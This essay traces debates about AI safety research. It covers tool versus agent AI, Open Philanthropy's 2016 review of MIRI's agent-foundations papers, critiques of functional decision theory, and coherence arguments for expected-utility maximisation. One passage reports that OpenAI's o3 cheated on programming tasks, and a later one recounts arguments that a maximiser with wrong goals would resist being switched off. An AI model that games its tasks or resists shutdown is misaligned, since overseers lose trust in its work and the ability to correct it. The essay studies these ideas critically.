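The pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that tools would be less intelligent and less useful than agents, so people would have strong reasons to turn tools into agents. Language models at first seemed to be evidence against this. In April 2023, a commenter under *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* thought both sides had been fairly wrong. The models had more general abilities than supporters of tool AI had expected, but were "extremely non-agentic". The commenter still expected agents to come later.

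Companies now sell agents that write and run software, browse the web and send email. A language model by itself only produces text, but a short program can carry out the commands in that text, give the model the results and prompt it for the next one. This is roughly the master program Tallinn described in 2011. Connecting models to such programs turned out to be both easy and tempting. Developers also train models to complete long tasks, so the ability to act no longer comes only from a program added afterwards.

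Karnofsky was right that general AI could first arrive as a tool, and people can still ask a model for a plan and then reject it. But the tool is safer only while people choose to use it that way, and they have a reason to stop, because an agent saves them work. A system that only gives answers is also not necessarily honest. When OpenAI's o3 cheated on its programming tasks, it was doing what its training rewarded, or something close to it. A tool trained in the same way could learn to produce answers that only look good.

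### The review of 2016

By 2016 MIRI's main programme was agent foundations, mathematical research on how an ideal agent should reason and decide. Open Philanthropy found this hard to evaluate because few people outside MIRI had the background. Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, asked MIRI for five of its best results from the previous 18 months. He mainly wanted work by newer staff, to gauge what further recruits might achieve.

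Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, Amodei, Paul Christiano, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, and two of them reviewed each of the four written papers. It also commissioned reviews from seven computer science professors and a graduate student. MIRI had not written up the fifth result, on "logical induction", and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a programme officer, assessed it, after hearing a presentation. Dewey also spent about 100 hours studying whether MIRI's research could make advanced AI safer. The advisers and staff then met for a day to compare their views.

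The outside reviewers filled in forms much like a journal referee's, with questions about novelty, correctness and earlier work, plus one about how long someone else would take to get the same results. *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (Open Philanthropy, 2016) made most of the reviews of the three finished papers public, and MIRI published its replies. Readers could therefore compare the criticisms with the replies, which they usually cannot do with a journal's reports.

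### A review in detail

The most damaging review was of *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, by Scott Garrabrant, MIRI's director Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor. They wanted a program that could predict the results of calculations before the calculations finish. The program can use predictions from a set of forecasters, and the goal is for it to do as well as the best of them. This is difficult because the correct answers arrive after delays that can grow without limit.

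The reviewer explained why no program can always succeed. If the answer to question *n* arrives *e*^*n* steps after the question, a program has only the first six answers after 1,000 steps, because the seventh takes about 1,097. Six answers are too few to determine which forecaster to trust. Garrabrant and his colleagues therefore assumed that at least one forecaster already makes the best possible predictions from the available evidence. They described an algorithm whose predictions eventually become as good as that forecaster's.

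The reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main theorem. One step used a rule that limits the chance of a random total exceeding a fixed threshold, but the threshold in the proof was itself random. The limit can fail when the threshold depends on the outcome. For example, the chance of rolling at least 5 on a die is 1/3, but the chance of rolling at least whatever number comes up is 1. The reviewer suggested a repair for this step and suspected that the whole proof could be fixed with considerable effort.

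The reviewer also said that the paper had missed one relevant result and wrongly described another as requiring a limit on delays, and asked why it had not tried the simplest standard algorithm, which gives more weight to forecasters with better records. Allowing unlimited computing power seemed close to self-defeating to the reviewer, because the problem arises only when computing power is limited. The reviewer estimated that a postdoc or junior professor with the right background could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, though a correct proof might take a month or two.

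Soares (2016) admitted in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor posted clarifications on two of the disputed points, and MIRI added them to the paper. Soares did not mention the random threshold in his reply.

Soares did answer the question about the standard algorithm. He pointed to an example in the paper that was designed to make the algorithm fail and that the reviewer had apparently overlooked. In it, one coin toss decides a long run of identical answers. After a run of heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads has an excellent record, and the algorithm comes to rely on that forecaster, although the next toss is still fifty-fifty. Soares also conceded that MIRI's notation was more unusual than it needed to be, because its researchers were not "natives" of the subfield.

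A second outside reviewer thought a competent graduate student could derive the main results in a day or two. Soares called that review "quite good" and agreed with nearly all of it. He said the paper mattered to MIRI only in combination with *Inductive Coherence*, another of the reviewed papers.

### The verdict and the grant

Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress on agent foundations and, more tentatively, that the research had little potential to reduce the risks from AI compared with other work it might fund. Its advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within twenty years. They thought that an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might take one to three years to produce about as much as they had reviewed, and that a supervised student would be substantially more productive. Even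 a critic of MIRI on the EA Forum found this comparison harsh, because the reviewers had seen only a selection of MIRI's work.

The exception was *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which had already appeared at a refereed conference. The paper considers software that installs a new version of itself only after checking a proof that the new version is safe. The new version must be able to check its own successor, and so on. Gödel's theorems prevent a consistent logical system of this kind from proving its own consistency, so the software cannot prove that its own reasoning is reliable. Fallenstein and Kumar worked around this by assuming that *n* very large infinite sets exist, which allows *n* layers of checking, and each version uses up one layer.

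The outside reviewer guessed that about twenty people in the world had the background to start such a project. As far as this reviewer knew, the result was the first general-purpose logic system on a computer to allow any chosen number of layers. But Fallenstein and Kumar had not tried it on real self-updating software, and did not seem to have built all the machinery this would need. The two advisers who reviewed the paper were less sure that it mattered for safety. One thought it about as promising as other safety research. The other found it impressive but less promising than usual, because future AI systems probably would not reason by proving theorems.

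Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year instead. It would not have given even this much for the papers alone. It also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work on aligning machines' values with people's and to encourage more researchers to enter the field. And it thought it might have misjudged the research, since Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic adviser.

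### MIRI's predictions

Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict them. Soares gave these probabilities for the outside reviewers' opinions:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither was impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Faulty or unconvincing proofs, and little added to existing knowledge |
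| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed, counting the advisers' reviews |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 25% | 65% | 10% | Very favourable |

He was right that most of the work would not impress them. But he had thought the last paper was unlikely to get a good review, and he had written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found serious technical flaws.

MIRI also warned that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, unless they had much more time to discuss the work. If that is true, bad reviews are weak evidence. Suppose there is a 50% chance that MIRI has made real progress, and that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if it has and 95% of the time if it has not. A bad review then lowers that chance only to 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.95), or about 46%.

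Yudkowsky had given a reason to expect this in comments he wrote before the reviews. He argued that useful safety techniques would probably have simple cores that looked obvious once found, and that when MIRI's mathematics looked difficult, it was often because its researchers were still confused. On this view, the difficulty of proving a result is a poor measure of its value, but it is also hard for MIRI to show an outsider that it is succeeding. The EA Forum critic doubted that experts could need so much extra explanation, especially since several people involved in the review had worked with MIRI before.

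Soares thought the real disagreement was about strategy. He thought advanced AI would be very hard to make safe unless people understood the principles of its reasoning, and he agreed with the advisers that by default nobody would. He hoped basic research could influence which kind of AI came first. Deep learning has since produced the most capable AI systems, so MIRI has not steered the field towards more principled designs as it hoped. This supports the advisers' view of how useful the research was, but it does not show that systems nobody understands are easy to make safe.

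### Logical induction

The result that outsiders could not review became the best known. Garrabrant and four colleagues released it as a paper in September 2016. The paper describes how to give sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that have not yet been proved or disproved. For example, someone who has not calculated a very distant digit of pi should give it about a 10% chance of being 7, even though the digit is already fixed.

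The method treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement proves true. The prices are good enough if no trader with a reasonably fast strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose shares in "this digit is 7" keep selling for 20 cents over a long series of distant digits. If a tenth of the digits are 7, a trader who sells one share in each statement can make an average of 10 cents per share indefinitely. Because the method rules out such unlimited profits, the price falls towards 10 cents.

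Soares traced the result to two of the papers that had disappointed the reviewers. *Inductive Coherence* dealt with logical relationships between statements, such as the fact that a digit cannot be both 3 and 7. *Asymptotic Convergence* dealt with patterns, such as how often each digit occurs. The simple methods for the two tasks did not work together, and attempts to combine them led to logical induction. A referee who judged either paper separately could correctly find its value modest without foreseeing what it would lead to.

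In an autumn fundraising post, MIRI pointed to discussions of the paper on two mathematics blogs. The EA Forum critic replied that the bloggers were already close to MIRI, and bet Carl Shulman $1,000, for charity, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not be more favourable. The critic lost the bet. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, after a machine learning researcher from outside MIRI reviewed logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical on balance, but it now saw a stronger case that MIRI's unusual approach might be extremely valuable.

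### What the funder's reviewers caught

Forum readers had already made parts of Karnofsky's 2012 case. Dai had written about faulty proofs, and Legg and Bider had suggested something like tool AI. The Institute could leave those comments unanswered, but it answered Karnofsky with two long official replies within about two months. Ordinary commenters still had trouble following the discussion. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* gave his second objection a separate thread because the original post was so long.

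The 2016 reviewers added specialist knowledge. *Asymptotic Convergence* had been online since April, but MIRI clarified its proof only after an expert in the relevant subfield had gone through it line by line. The funder also had to judge the total value of MIRI's work, which meant comparing a year and a half of results with a graduate student's output, or with what the same money could buy elsewhere. Someone commenting on a single post has no reason to make those comparisons.

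Commissioned reviewers were not always thorough. One professor left several questions about *Inductive Coherence* blank and admitted looking at two or three other MIRI papers "not very carefully". The reviewers who best understood MIRI's aims were also the least independent. Christiano, for example, had written papers with its staff. Soares had a financial reason to defend the papers, because MIRI hoped its grant would be renewed. But he wrote his replies after Open Philanthropy had decided on the first grant, and he conceded a good deal.

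Few forum posts could get this much attention. Open Philanthropy used twelve reviewers, and MIRI's senior staff spent so much time helping them that Open Philanthropy intended part of its $500,000 grant to compensate MIRI.

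## One decision theory before forum readers and journal referees

Decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, was part of the agent foundations programme that Open Philanthropy had reviewed in 2016. MIRI's main idea in this field was also submitted to a philosophy journal. The referee later published his report, so readers can compare his objections with those on LessWrong.

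Most philosophers who work on decision theory defend one of two theories. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects. Evidential decision theory recommends the act that would be the best news, because people who perform it tend to end up better off. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed a third. They argued that an agent should treat its choice as the output of a procedure that may also be running elsewhere, such as in the mind of someone predicting what the agent will do. The agent should then ask which output would lead to the best outcome.

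### Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes

The philosopher Robert Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969. Box A contains $1,000 and box B is closed. A player can take both boxes or only box B. A reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if she expected the player to take both. Causal decision theorists take both, because the choice cannot change what is in the boxes. Evidential decision theorists take only box B, because people who do so usually find it full.

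In a later version, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, so the player sees whether the million is there before choosing. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and each player follows a fixed policy:

| Policy | If box B is full | If box B is empty | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

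The first average is 0.99 × $1,000,000, since the predictor leaves the box empty 1% of the time. The second is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000. A player who always takes only box B therefore wins 90 times as much on average. But someone standing in front of the boxes gets $1,000 more by taking both, whether box B is full or empty.

Both standard theories recommend taking both boxes here. Evidential decision theorists change their advice because the player can already see the money, so the choice gives no further evidence about whether it is there. Functional decision theory recommends leaving the $1,000 behind even when the player can see the million.

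Yudkowsky and Soares knew this looked odd, and compared it with a problem in which a driver finds someone dying in the desert. She will take them to the city only if she expects them to pay her $1,000 on arrival. She is 99% accurate at spotting lies, but cannot make anyone pay. If being rescued is worth $1,000,000, the payoffs match those of the transparent boxes, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving box A. Yet many people think the passenger should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares concluded that intuitions about the boxes depend too much on how the problem is told to settle the question.

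### From mailing lists to a paper

Wei Dai credited the forums with "updateless decision theory", which Dai described on LessWrong in 2009. An updateless agent compares complete policies, each specifying a response to every possible observation. It judges them by the probabilities it had before it observed anything. With the transparent boxes, it chooses the policy with an expected payoff of $990,000 over the one with an expected payoff of $11,000.

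Yudkowsky wrote up a related theory in 2010. He wanted to show that Newcomb's problem differs from a case in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Evidential decision theorists refuse to smoke in this case because smoking would be evidence that they have the lesion. Yudkowsky imagined giving a causal decision theorist the chance to make two binding promises in advance. They would promise to take one box, since the predictor would then fill it, but they would not promise to give up smoking, since that would not prevent cancer. He concluded that a good theory should both take one box and smoke, which neither standard theory does.

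LessWrong users also looked for cases that would break the new theories. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) cites a post from the site about an agent with more computing power than its predictor. The agent can work out what the predictor predicted, so it regards the prediction as settled and takes both boxes. If the predictor can foresee this, she leaves box B empty, and the agent's better reasoning costs it a million dollars.

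The 2017 paper put these ideas into the notation that philosophers and computer scientists use for causes. A causal decision theorist chooses the act *a* with the highest value of

E(V | do(act = *a*)).

Here E(V) is the expected value of the outcome. The "do" means setting one variable by hand and recalculating whatever depends on it, while leaving everything else alone. The predictor's decision does not depend on the physical act, so it stays fixed. A functional decision theorist instead chooses the *a* with the highest value of

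E(V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)).

FDT(P, G, *x*) is the theory's output for an agent with beliefs P, a map G of what depends on what, and observations *x*. The prediction depends on this output. Yudkowsky and Soares compared the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other.

The comparison also shows the theory's main difficulty. What a fixed procedure does with a fixed input is a mathematical fact. If the procedure takes one box, asking what would happen if it took two is like asking what would happen if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions "counterpossibles". Yudkowsky and Soares admitted that nobody had a satisfactory account of how to reason about them, and called this their theory's main drawback relative to causal decision theory.

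### Schwarz's report

Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who works on decision theory, published much of his referee report on his blog in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). He explained that he made an exception because the paper's authors were well known outside academia. The paper had already been through one round of revision. Schwarz had recommended that the journal accept a resubmission with major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper.

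Schwarz complained that the paper mixed up two questions: what would happen if the player took one box, and what would happen if functional decision theory recommended taking one box. Suppose box B is visibly empty. In ordinary English, a player who took it would get an empty box, but the paper seemed to imply that they would get a million. The difference is even clearer with blackmail. The theory recommends refusing to pay because blackmailers tend to leave people alone if they expect a refusal. But someone who is left alone has no demand to refuse. Schwarz advised the authors to drop their claims about the first question and define the theory entirely by the second.

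His complaint about the wording is still valid, but his example does not quite fit the 2017 version of the paper, where the predictor considers only what the player would do on seeing two full boxes. In that version, the theory allows a player who sees an empty box to take both, which raises the average payoff from $990,000 to $990,010.

Schwarz thought the paper said far too little about counterpossibles. Mathematicians sometimes suppose a falsehood to refute it, but they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. On that approach, if the theory recommended taking both boxes, box B would be empty, and it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. An agent could refuse to draw some of these conclusions, but it would then be certain of basic arithmetic while accepting something that basic arithmetic rules out, so its probabilities would be inconsistent.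 Schwarz also asked whether changing the theory's output for one problem would change its output for others. If so, the theory might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another situation.

Yudkowsky and Soares had found this gap themselves, and people on LessWrong had been working on it for years. Schwarz showed that it also undermined another of their claims. The philosopher James Joyce had proved a theorem that derives the rule of maximising expected utility from more basic conditions on preferences and beliefs, and Yudkowsky and Soares said that it applied to their theory too. Schwarz replied that the theory seems to break two conditions at the start of the theorem: supposing an act must leave the agent with consistent probabilities, and must make it certain that the act occurs. But if an agent supposes that its theory prescribes refusing blackmailers, it will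 probably conclude that nobody blackmails it, so it never gets to refuse. The people who first replied to the report on LessWrong did not take up this objection, which required someone who knew the theorem well.

Schwarz also named an earlier proposal, Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory", that closely resembled the new one and that the paper had not discussed. He objected to the paper's claim that evidential decision theory forces an agent who is certain of taking one box to take it. The claim assumes that nobody can assign a value to an option with zero probability, an assumption many people have disputed. Neither his published complaints nor the main critique on LessWrong mentions an arithmetic error in the 2017 version, which gives an evidential agent's expected winnings as $999,000 instead of $990,000.

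Yudkowsky and Soares relied most heavily on the claim that people who follow their theory do better. They restricted it to "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in the problem at hand. Schwarz answered that causal decision theorists would not call Newcomb's problem fair in this sense, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Causal decision theorists would compare two players who face the same boxes with the same contents, and the one who takes both always gets more. Yudkowsky and Soares compared averages over many players, where those who take one box get more, so choosing either measure already favors one theory.

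Schwarz kept his opinion of the theory separate from his verdict on the paper. He rejected the theory mainly because he found its advice insane. He thought that someone who could escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, once, should obviously pay. He conceded that this was not much of an objection, since neither side could prove its judgement from neutral premises. He said that published papers rarely convince him, so his disagreement was no reason to reject this one. He judged the paper on whether it made a significant point, explained it clearly, dealt properly with earlier work and supported its claims with coherent arguments. In his view it met only the first of these standards, but could probably have been published after a few more rounds of revision.

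### The Procreation case

Schwarz also invented a problem in which, he argued, followers of the theory do worse. Someone is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make life miserable, though still better than never having existed. They also have reason to think their father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended not having children, the father would probably have had none. A follower of the theory therefore has children and is miserable. A causal decision theorist in the same position has no children and lives happily.

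In January 2022 a commenter on the blog objected that the problem changes with the theory of the person facing it. Some invented numbers help to test this. Suppose that a happy life is worth 10, a miserable life 1 and no life 0. If the father's theory recommends against children, there is a 5% chance that the child exists anyway. Functional decision theory then compares a certain 1 with 5% of 10, which is 0.5, and recommends having children. The table shows the average result for each child, counted from before the father's decision:

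| | Father followed functional theory | Father followed causal theory |
|---|---|---|
| Child follows functional theory | 1 | 0.5 |
| Child follows causal theory | 10 | 0.5 |

Given the same father, the causal child never does worse than the functional child and can do much better, which supports Schwarz. But if father and child share a theory, the functional family gets 1 and the causal family gets 0.5. The commenter was right that Schwarz's comparison gives the causal child the benefit of a functional father. The example still shows that a person can follow functional decision theory and have a worse life than they could have had.

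Another commenter argued in October 2022 that the case was impossible, because the father had no similar reason to have children. Schwarz answered that he had said only that the child had reason to believe the father faced the same choice. People can believe this even if it is false, so the objection fails.

### Replies to the referee

LessWrong users discussed the report in a January 2019 thread called *On Functional Decision Theory (Wolfgang Schwarz)*. One reader said Schwarz's examples could not happen, since nobody blackmails a person who is certain to refuse. This was a bad defence, and it was corrected in the same thread. Another reader pointed out that a blackmailer may be ignorant, careless or bad at predicting, and a reader who checked the paper found that it gave the same advice for blackmailers who are reliable but not perfect. Schwarz confirmed on his blog that he had meant fallible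 predictors.

A user called dxu wrote a longer reply that became well known on the site. In it, dxu argued that Schwarz had unknowingly assumed that how a person got into a situation is irrelevant to what they should do there. Someone facing blackmail might be real, or might exist only in the blackmailer's prediction. Refusing makes it likely that they are only part of a prediction, and protects the real person.

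A reader objected that a blackmailer who only notices that somebody looks nervous does not create a conscious copy of them. And if victims might be simulations, causal decision theory can already justify refusing, because a simulated refusal causes the blackmailer to leave the real person alone. dxu had allowed that the predicted person might not exist, but it is hard to see how somebody could be unsure whether they themselves exist. These objections are convincing, so dxu's story explains how the theory's supporters think but gives others little reason to agree.

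In 2022, a commenter on Schwarz's blog replied more precisely that the theory does recommend paying if the demand is small enough and some blackmailers act without predicting anything. Suppose exposure would cost $100,000 and the blackmailer wants $1. Someone who always pays loses $1, while someone who always refuses meets only the blackmailers who do not predict. If these are a fraction *u* of the total, refusing costs $100,000 × *u* on average, so the theory recommends paying if *u* is more than 1 in 100,000. Schwarz agreed that it might, but noted that it would still recommend refusing a more reliable blackmailer. So he was right that the theory sometimes gives the advice he finds insane, but only in stranger situations than his readers might have pictured.

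Unlike an anonymous referee, Schwarz kept answering people for almost four years, and one exchange troubled him. He had argued that Newcomb's problem hardly ever arises in real life. A commenter who also criticized functional decision theory described an aircraft controlled by a majority vote of three autopilots. Schwarz changed this to three human pilots with the same data. Each pilot's vote matters only when the other two disagree, and disagreement suggests a fault, in which case the plane should divert. So under causal decision theory, all three should apparently vote to divert, even on a normal flight. Schwarz called this perplexing and admitted that such a case would be relatively easy to set up, but he still thought functional decision theory was crazy.

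### MacAskill's critique

William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of the effective altruism movement, brought the academic case to LessWrong in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). He wrote that Carl Shulman had suggested the post as a quick way to understand why the forum and academic philosophers disagreed. He apologised for its sloppiness and warned that he would probably not have time to answer comments.

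MacAskill's main example has two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn the player to death, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the player and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying that she predicted "right", and the bomb is in the left box. He argued that functional decision theory tells the player to take the left box and burn. This breaks a principle he called Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent who is certain of the situation and the payoffs to choose the option with the highest payoff.

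The theory's supporters compare policies from the standpoint of someone choosing before the prediction is made. Always taking the left box kills the player once in 10^24 cases and otherwise costs nothing, while always taking the right box costs $100 every time. The first policy has the lower expected cost unless burning to death is worse than losing $10^26. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher who had commented on a draft, compared MacAskill to a gambler who makes an excellent bet, loses, and then complains that the bet was irrational.

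A commenter pointed out that the example didn't specify whether the simulated player also saw a bomb. If the simulated player did not, a real player who sees one knows that the predictor has made her extremely rare mistake, and even an updateless agent takes the right box. If the simulated player did, players cannot tell whether they are real. A selfish person would still choose the right box, since a simulation has nothing to lose. Dai's theory cannot represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". The commenter thought this was a problem for a theory meant for humans, though perhaps not for one meant for AI.

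A member of MIRI's staff attacked the principle of Guaranteed Payoffs. Suppose a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin that wins $2 or loses $1, but pays winners only if she expects they would have paid after losing. People who keep their word gain 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. People who follow Guaranteed Payoffs refuse to pay when they lose, so the predictor doesn't pay them when they win. The staff member admitted that the case for counting more than an act's own effects had not been "as compelling as I'd like it to be".

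MacAskill had already answered cases like this by saying that being the sort of person who pays could be the best disposition, even though each act of paying was a mistake. Demski replied that causal and evidential decision theorists who could choose how to make their later decisions would often choose something like functional decision theory, while functional decision theorists would keep their own. This is an advantage if the task is to design an agent, but it does not prove that the best design always performs the rational act. Neither side found an argument that the other had to accept.

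MacAskill also argued that if a predictor knew only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, the theory would recommend taking both boxes, contrary to the intuition behind it. Several readers replied that this is the right advice, because an English player cannot become Scottish by giving up $1,000. Their reply holds when nationality alone decides what is in the box.

He also imagined someone who used to prefer avocado sandwiches and has since found they prefer hummus, but still has to order avocado because the theory relies on old probabilities. Demski correctly answered that the best policy from the start was to order whichever sandwich one turned out to like.

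MacAskill's complaint about sudden jumps is harder to dismiss. If a simple physical process gradually turns into a predictor, at some point the theory's recommendation switches from taking two boxes to taking one. Readers replied that every theory has such switches, since a small change in price can make a traveller switch hotels. But the traveller switches when the two hotels are almost equally good. If a process either counts as a predictor or doesn't, with nothing in between, the theory's value for taking one box could jump by most of a million dollars. The readers' reply works only if the dependence comes in degrees, and nobody can say whether it does without the missing account of counterpossibles.

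Demski called that gap a grave difficulty and said it would seem damning if some other theory could avoid it. He also agreed that the paper had "dropped the ball" by not defining fair problems in a simple setting. An earlier LessWrong post had shown how to do this, using single-player games in which the best policy is the one with the highest average payoff from the start. Forum readers therefore had a clearer version of the paper's central claim than the journal received. In response to Schwarz's worry about inconsistent probabilities, Demski pointed to logical induction, which handles uncertainty about mathematics, but he acknowledged that it did not yet provide the suppositions the theory needs.

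Demski also argued that causal decision theory faces the same problem, because physics is mathematics and any supposition about a different act is therefore ultimately mathematical. A reader objected that physicists can describe a system mathematically and still ask what would happen if its state suddenly changed. Demski agreed and withdrew the argument.

### Publication in the *Journal of Philosophy*

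A different paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, got the theory into a leading journal. Soares wrote it with Ben Levinstein, an academic decision theorist. MIRI announced it in March 2017, saying that the theory gained more utility than all earlier theories in every case considered (*New paper*, 2017). A version for a workshop in Seattle followed that May (Soares and Levinstein, 2017), and the *Journal of Philosophy* published the paper three years later (Levinstein and Soares, 2020).

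The title comes from an old problem in which Death tells a man in Damascus that he will come for him tomorrow. Death works from a book, written in advance, that lists where each person will die. The man can stay, or spend a sleepless night fleeing to Aleppo. Under causal decision theory, the more certain he is that he will be in one city, the better the other looks, so he never reaches a stable decision. A functional decision theorist reasons that the book will list whichever city their decision procedure picks, so they may as well stay and avoid the sleepless night.

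The workshop abstract said that both standard theories faced "fatal counterexamples". The published abstract omits "fatal". Schwarz had made a similar complaint about the other paper, saying that many experts do not think either theory has been refuted, but there is no public record of who asked for the change to the abstract.

The journal accepted the paper even though the largest gap in its theory remained. Levinstein and Soares admitted that the theory needed a better worked-out account of counterpossibles to succeed. This fits Schwarz's explanation of why the other paper failed. An editor can publish an incomplete theory that many referees think is false, provided the authors present it carefully and say clearly what is missing.

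Publication persuaded few people to accept functional decision theory, and Levinstein himself apparently doesn't accept it. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2023) refers in passing to the "flaws, whatever they may be" of functional decision theory and another rival theory.

### Later exchanges

Academic philosophers took up the objections from the two blog posts. *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* cites Schwarz and MacAskill, and in it Kocurek tries to solve the problem they raised, although he prefers causal decision theory himself. He points out that "my procedure" can mean the particular function I use, or whichever function I use. With the second meaning, an agent can suppose a different output by supposing that it used a different function, which is false but not impossible. Schwarz had suggested something similar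 in his report. Yudkowsky and Soares had considered a related idea and decided that it had the same difficulty, since the agent would still have to imagine predictors responding to a function it does not use.

Kocurek thinks his version works for most people because they do not know exactly how they make decisions. It does not help an agent that is certain of its own procedure, such as an AI that can read its source code. For such agents, he proposes treating the impossible supposition as a change in what the agent's words mean, which would keep the probabilities consistent. He does not claim to have a complete theory, but his proposals make Schwarz's objection look less like a proof that the decision theory cannot work.

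In June 2026 a blogger repeated many of the older objections in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* and added one about two predictors. One checks for a gene that nearly always goes with taking both boxes. The other simulates the player and always makes the same prediction as the first. The blogger argued that functional decision theory recommends taking both boxes with the first predictor and one box with the second, which makes no sense if their predictions never differ. A reader replied that if the simulation matches the gene whatever the player decides, its result does not depend on the decision either, so the theory recommends taking both boxes each time. The reply works for this example, but it again requires knowing which things depend on the decision.

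The blogger first wrote that one academic decision theorist, Levinstein, accepted the theory, then corrected the number to zero. By July the post had scored −13 on LessWrong and 7 on the EA Forum, where a commenter called its tone insulting. Another post, on 8 July, proposed reframing LessWrong's approach as "commitment theory" and scored 61. The new name fits MacAskill's suggestion that these theories describe what sort of agent to be and leave open which act is rational once the agent sees the boxes.

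## Late corrections to the arguments from coherence and power-seeking

Philosophers looked for flaws in functional decision theory because its advice sounds wrong. Two other arguments sounded right to many forum readers, and their gaps took longer to find. The first is that a capable agent must act as if it were maximising a single score, or others can exploit it. The second is that agents with almost any goal will tend to seek power.

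In a 2020 interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Bostrom's institute in Oxford, said that the classic arguments for AI risk, mainly Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's, had received too little scrutiny given how much people relied on them. He still supported work on AI safety.

### Money pumps and utility functions

Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, strongly enough to pay $1 for each swap. If it starts with A, it pays $1 to swap A for C, another to swap C for B, and a third to swap B for A. It now has A again and is $3 poorer. A trader can repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money, so philosophers call this a "money pump".

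Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, applied this reasoning to AI in 2007. He argued that a system can avoid all such losses only if it acts as though it gave every outcome a number, called its utility, and chose the action with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Yudkowsky later wrote of "multiple spotlights all shining on the same core mathematical structure", meaning that many separate theorems point to expected utility. People often went on to argue that a powerful maximiser with slightly wrong goals would gather resources and resist being switched off.

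The best known of the theorems is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns choices between lotteries, which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent's choices maximise expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent likes one at least as much as the other.
2. Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
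3. Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds.
4. Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The agent that loses $3 a cycle breaks the second condition.

### Shah's objection: any behaviour maximises something

In December 2018 Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, pointed out on the Alignment Forum that every possible behaviour maximises some utility function. For any agent, let *h* be everything that has happened so far, and define U(*h*, *a*) as 1 if *a* is the action the agent would take after *h*, and 0 otherwise. The agent then gets the maximum score at every step, even if it is a robot that twitches at random, which nobody would describe as having a goal.

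The same trick makes the behavior of the agent in the money pump coherent. If it values histories in which it goes round in circles, it has spent $3 on what it wanted. The cycle is a mistake only if the agent cares about what it ends up with, and the theorem does not require this. Shah also considered a universe that an AI can predict perfectly, where the conditions about probabilities hardly matter and the theorem requires little more than transitive preferences. He thought it should seem very strange that human extinction could follow from that.

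One of the first commenters had co-written an earlier paper containing the same construction, and noticed a mistake in Shah's version. If the world can end, the agent might give up a point now to survive and collect more later. The commenter proposed giving the agent no more points after it first departs from the expected action. Shah agreed and said he had assumed the world would not end. He later found that an older philosophy paper already contained essentially all of his post's technical content.

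Most critics accepted the mathematics. One reviewer argued that Yudkowsky had meant only the weaker claim that expected utility is the right way to model an agent that has goals. Shah replied that readers came away with the stronger claim whether or not Yudkowsky had intended it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* also called the argument technically sound, but said it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. It matters whether treating a system as a maximiser helps people predict what it will do. Someone who knows that a chess program's goal is to win can predict a lot about its play. The twitching robot's utility function is no help in predicting its behaviour, because nobody can write the function down without already knowing every twitch.

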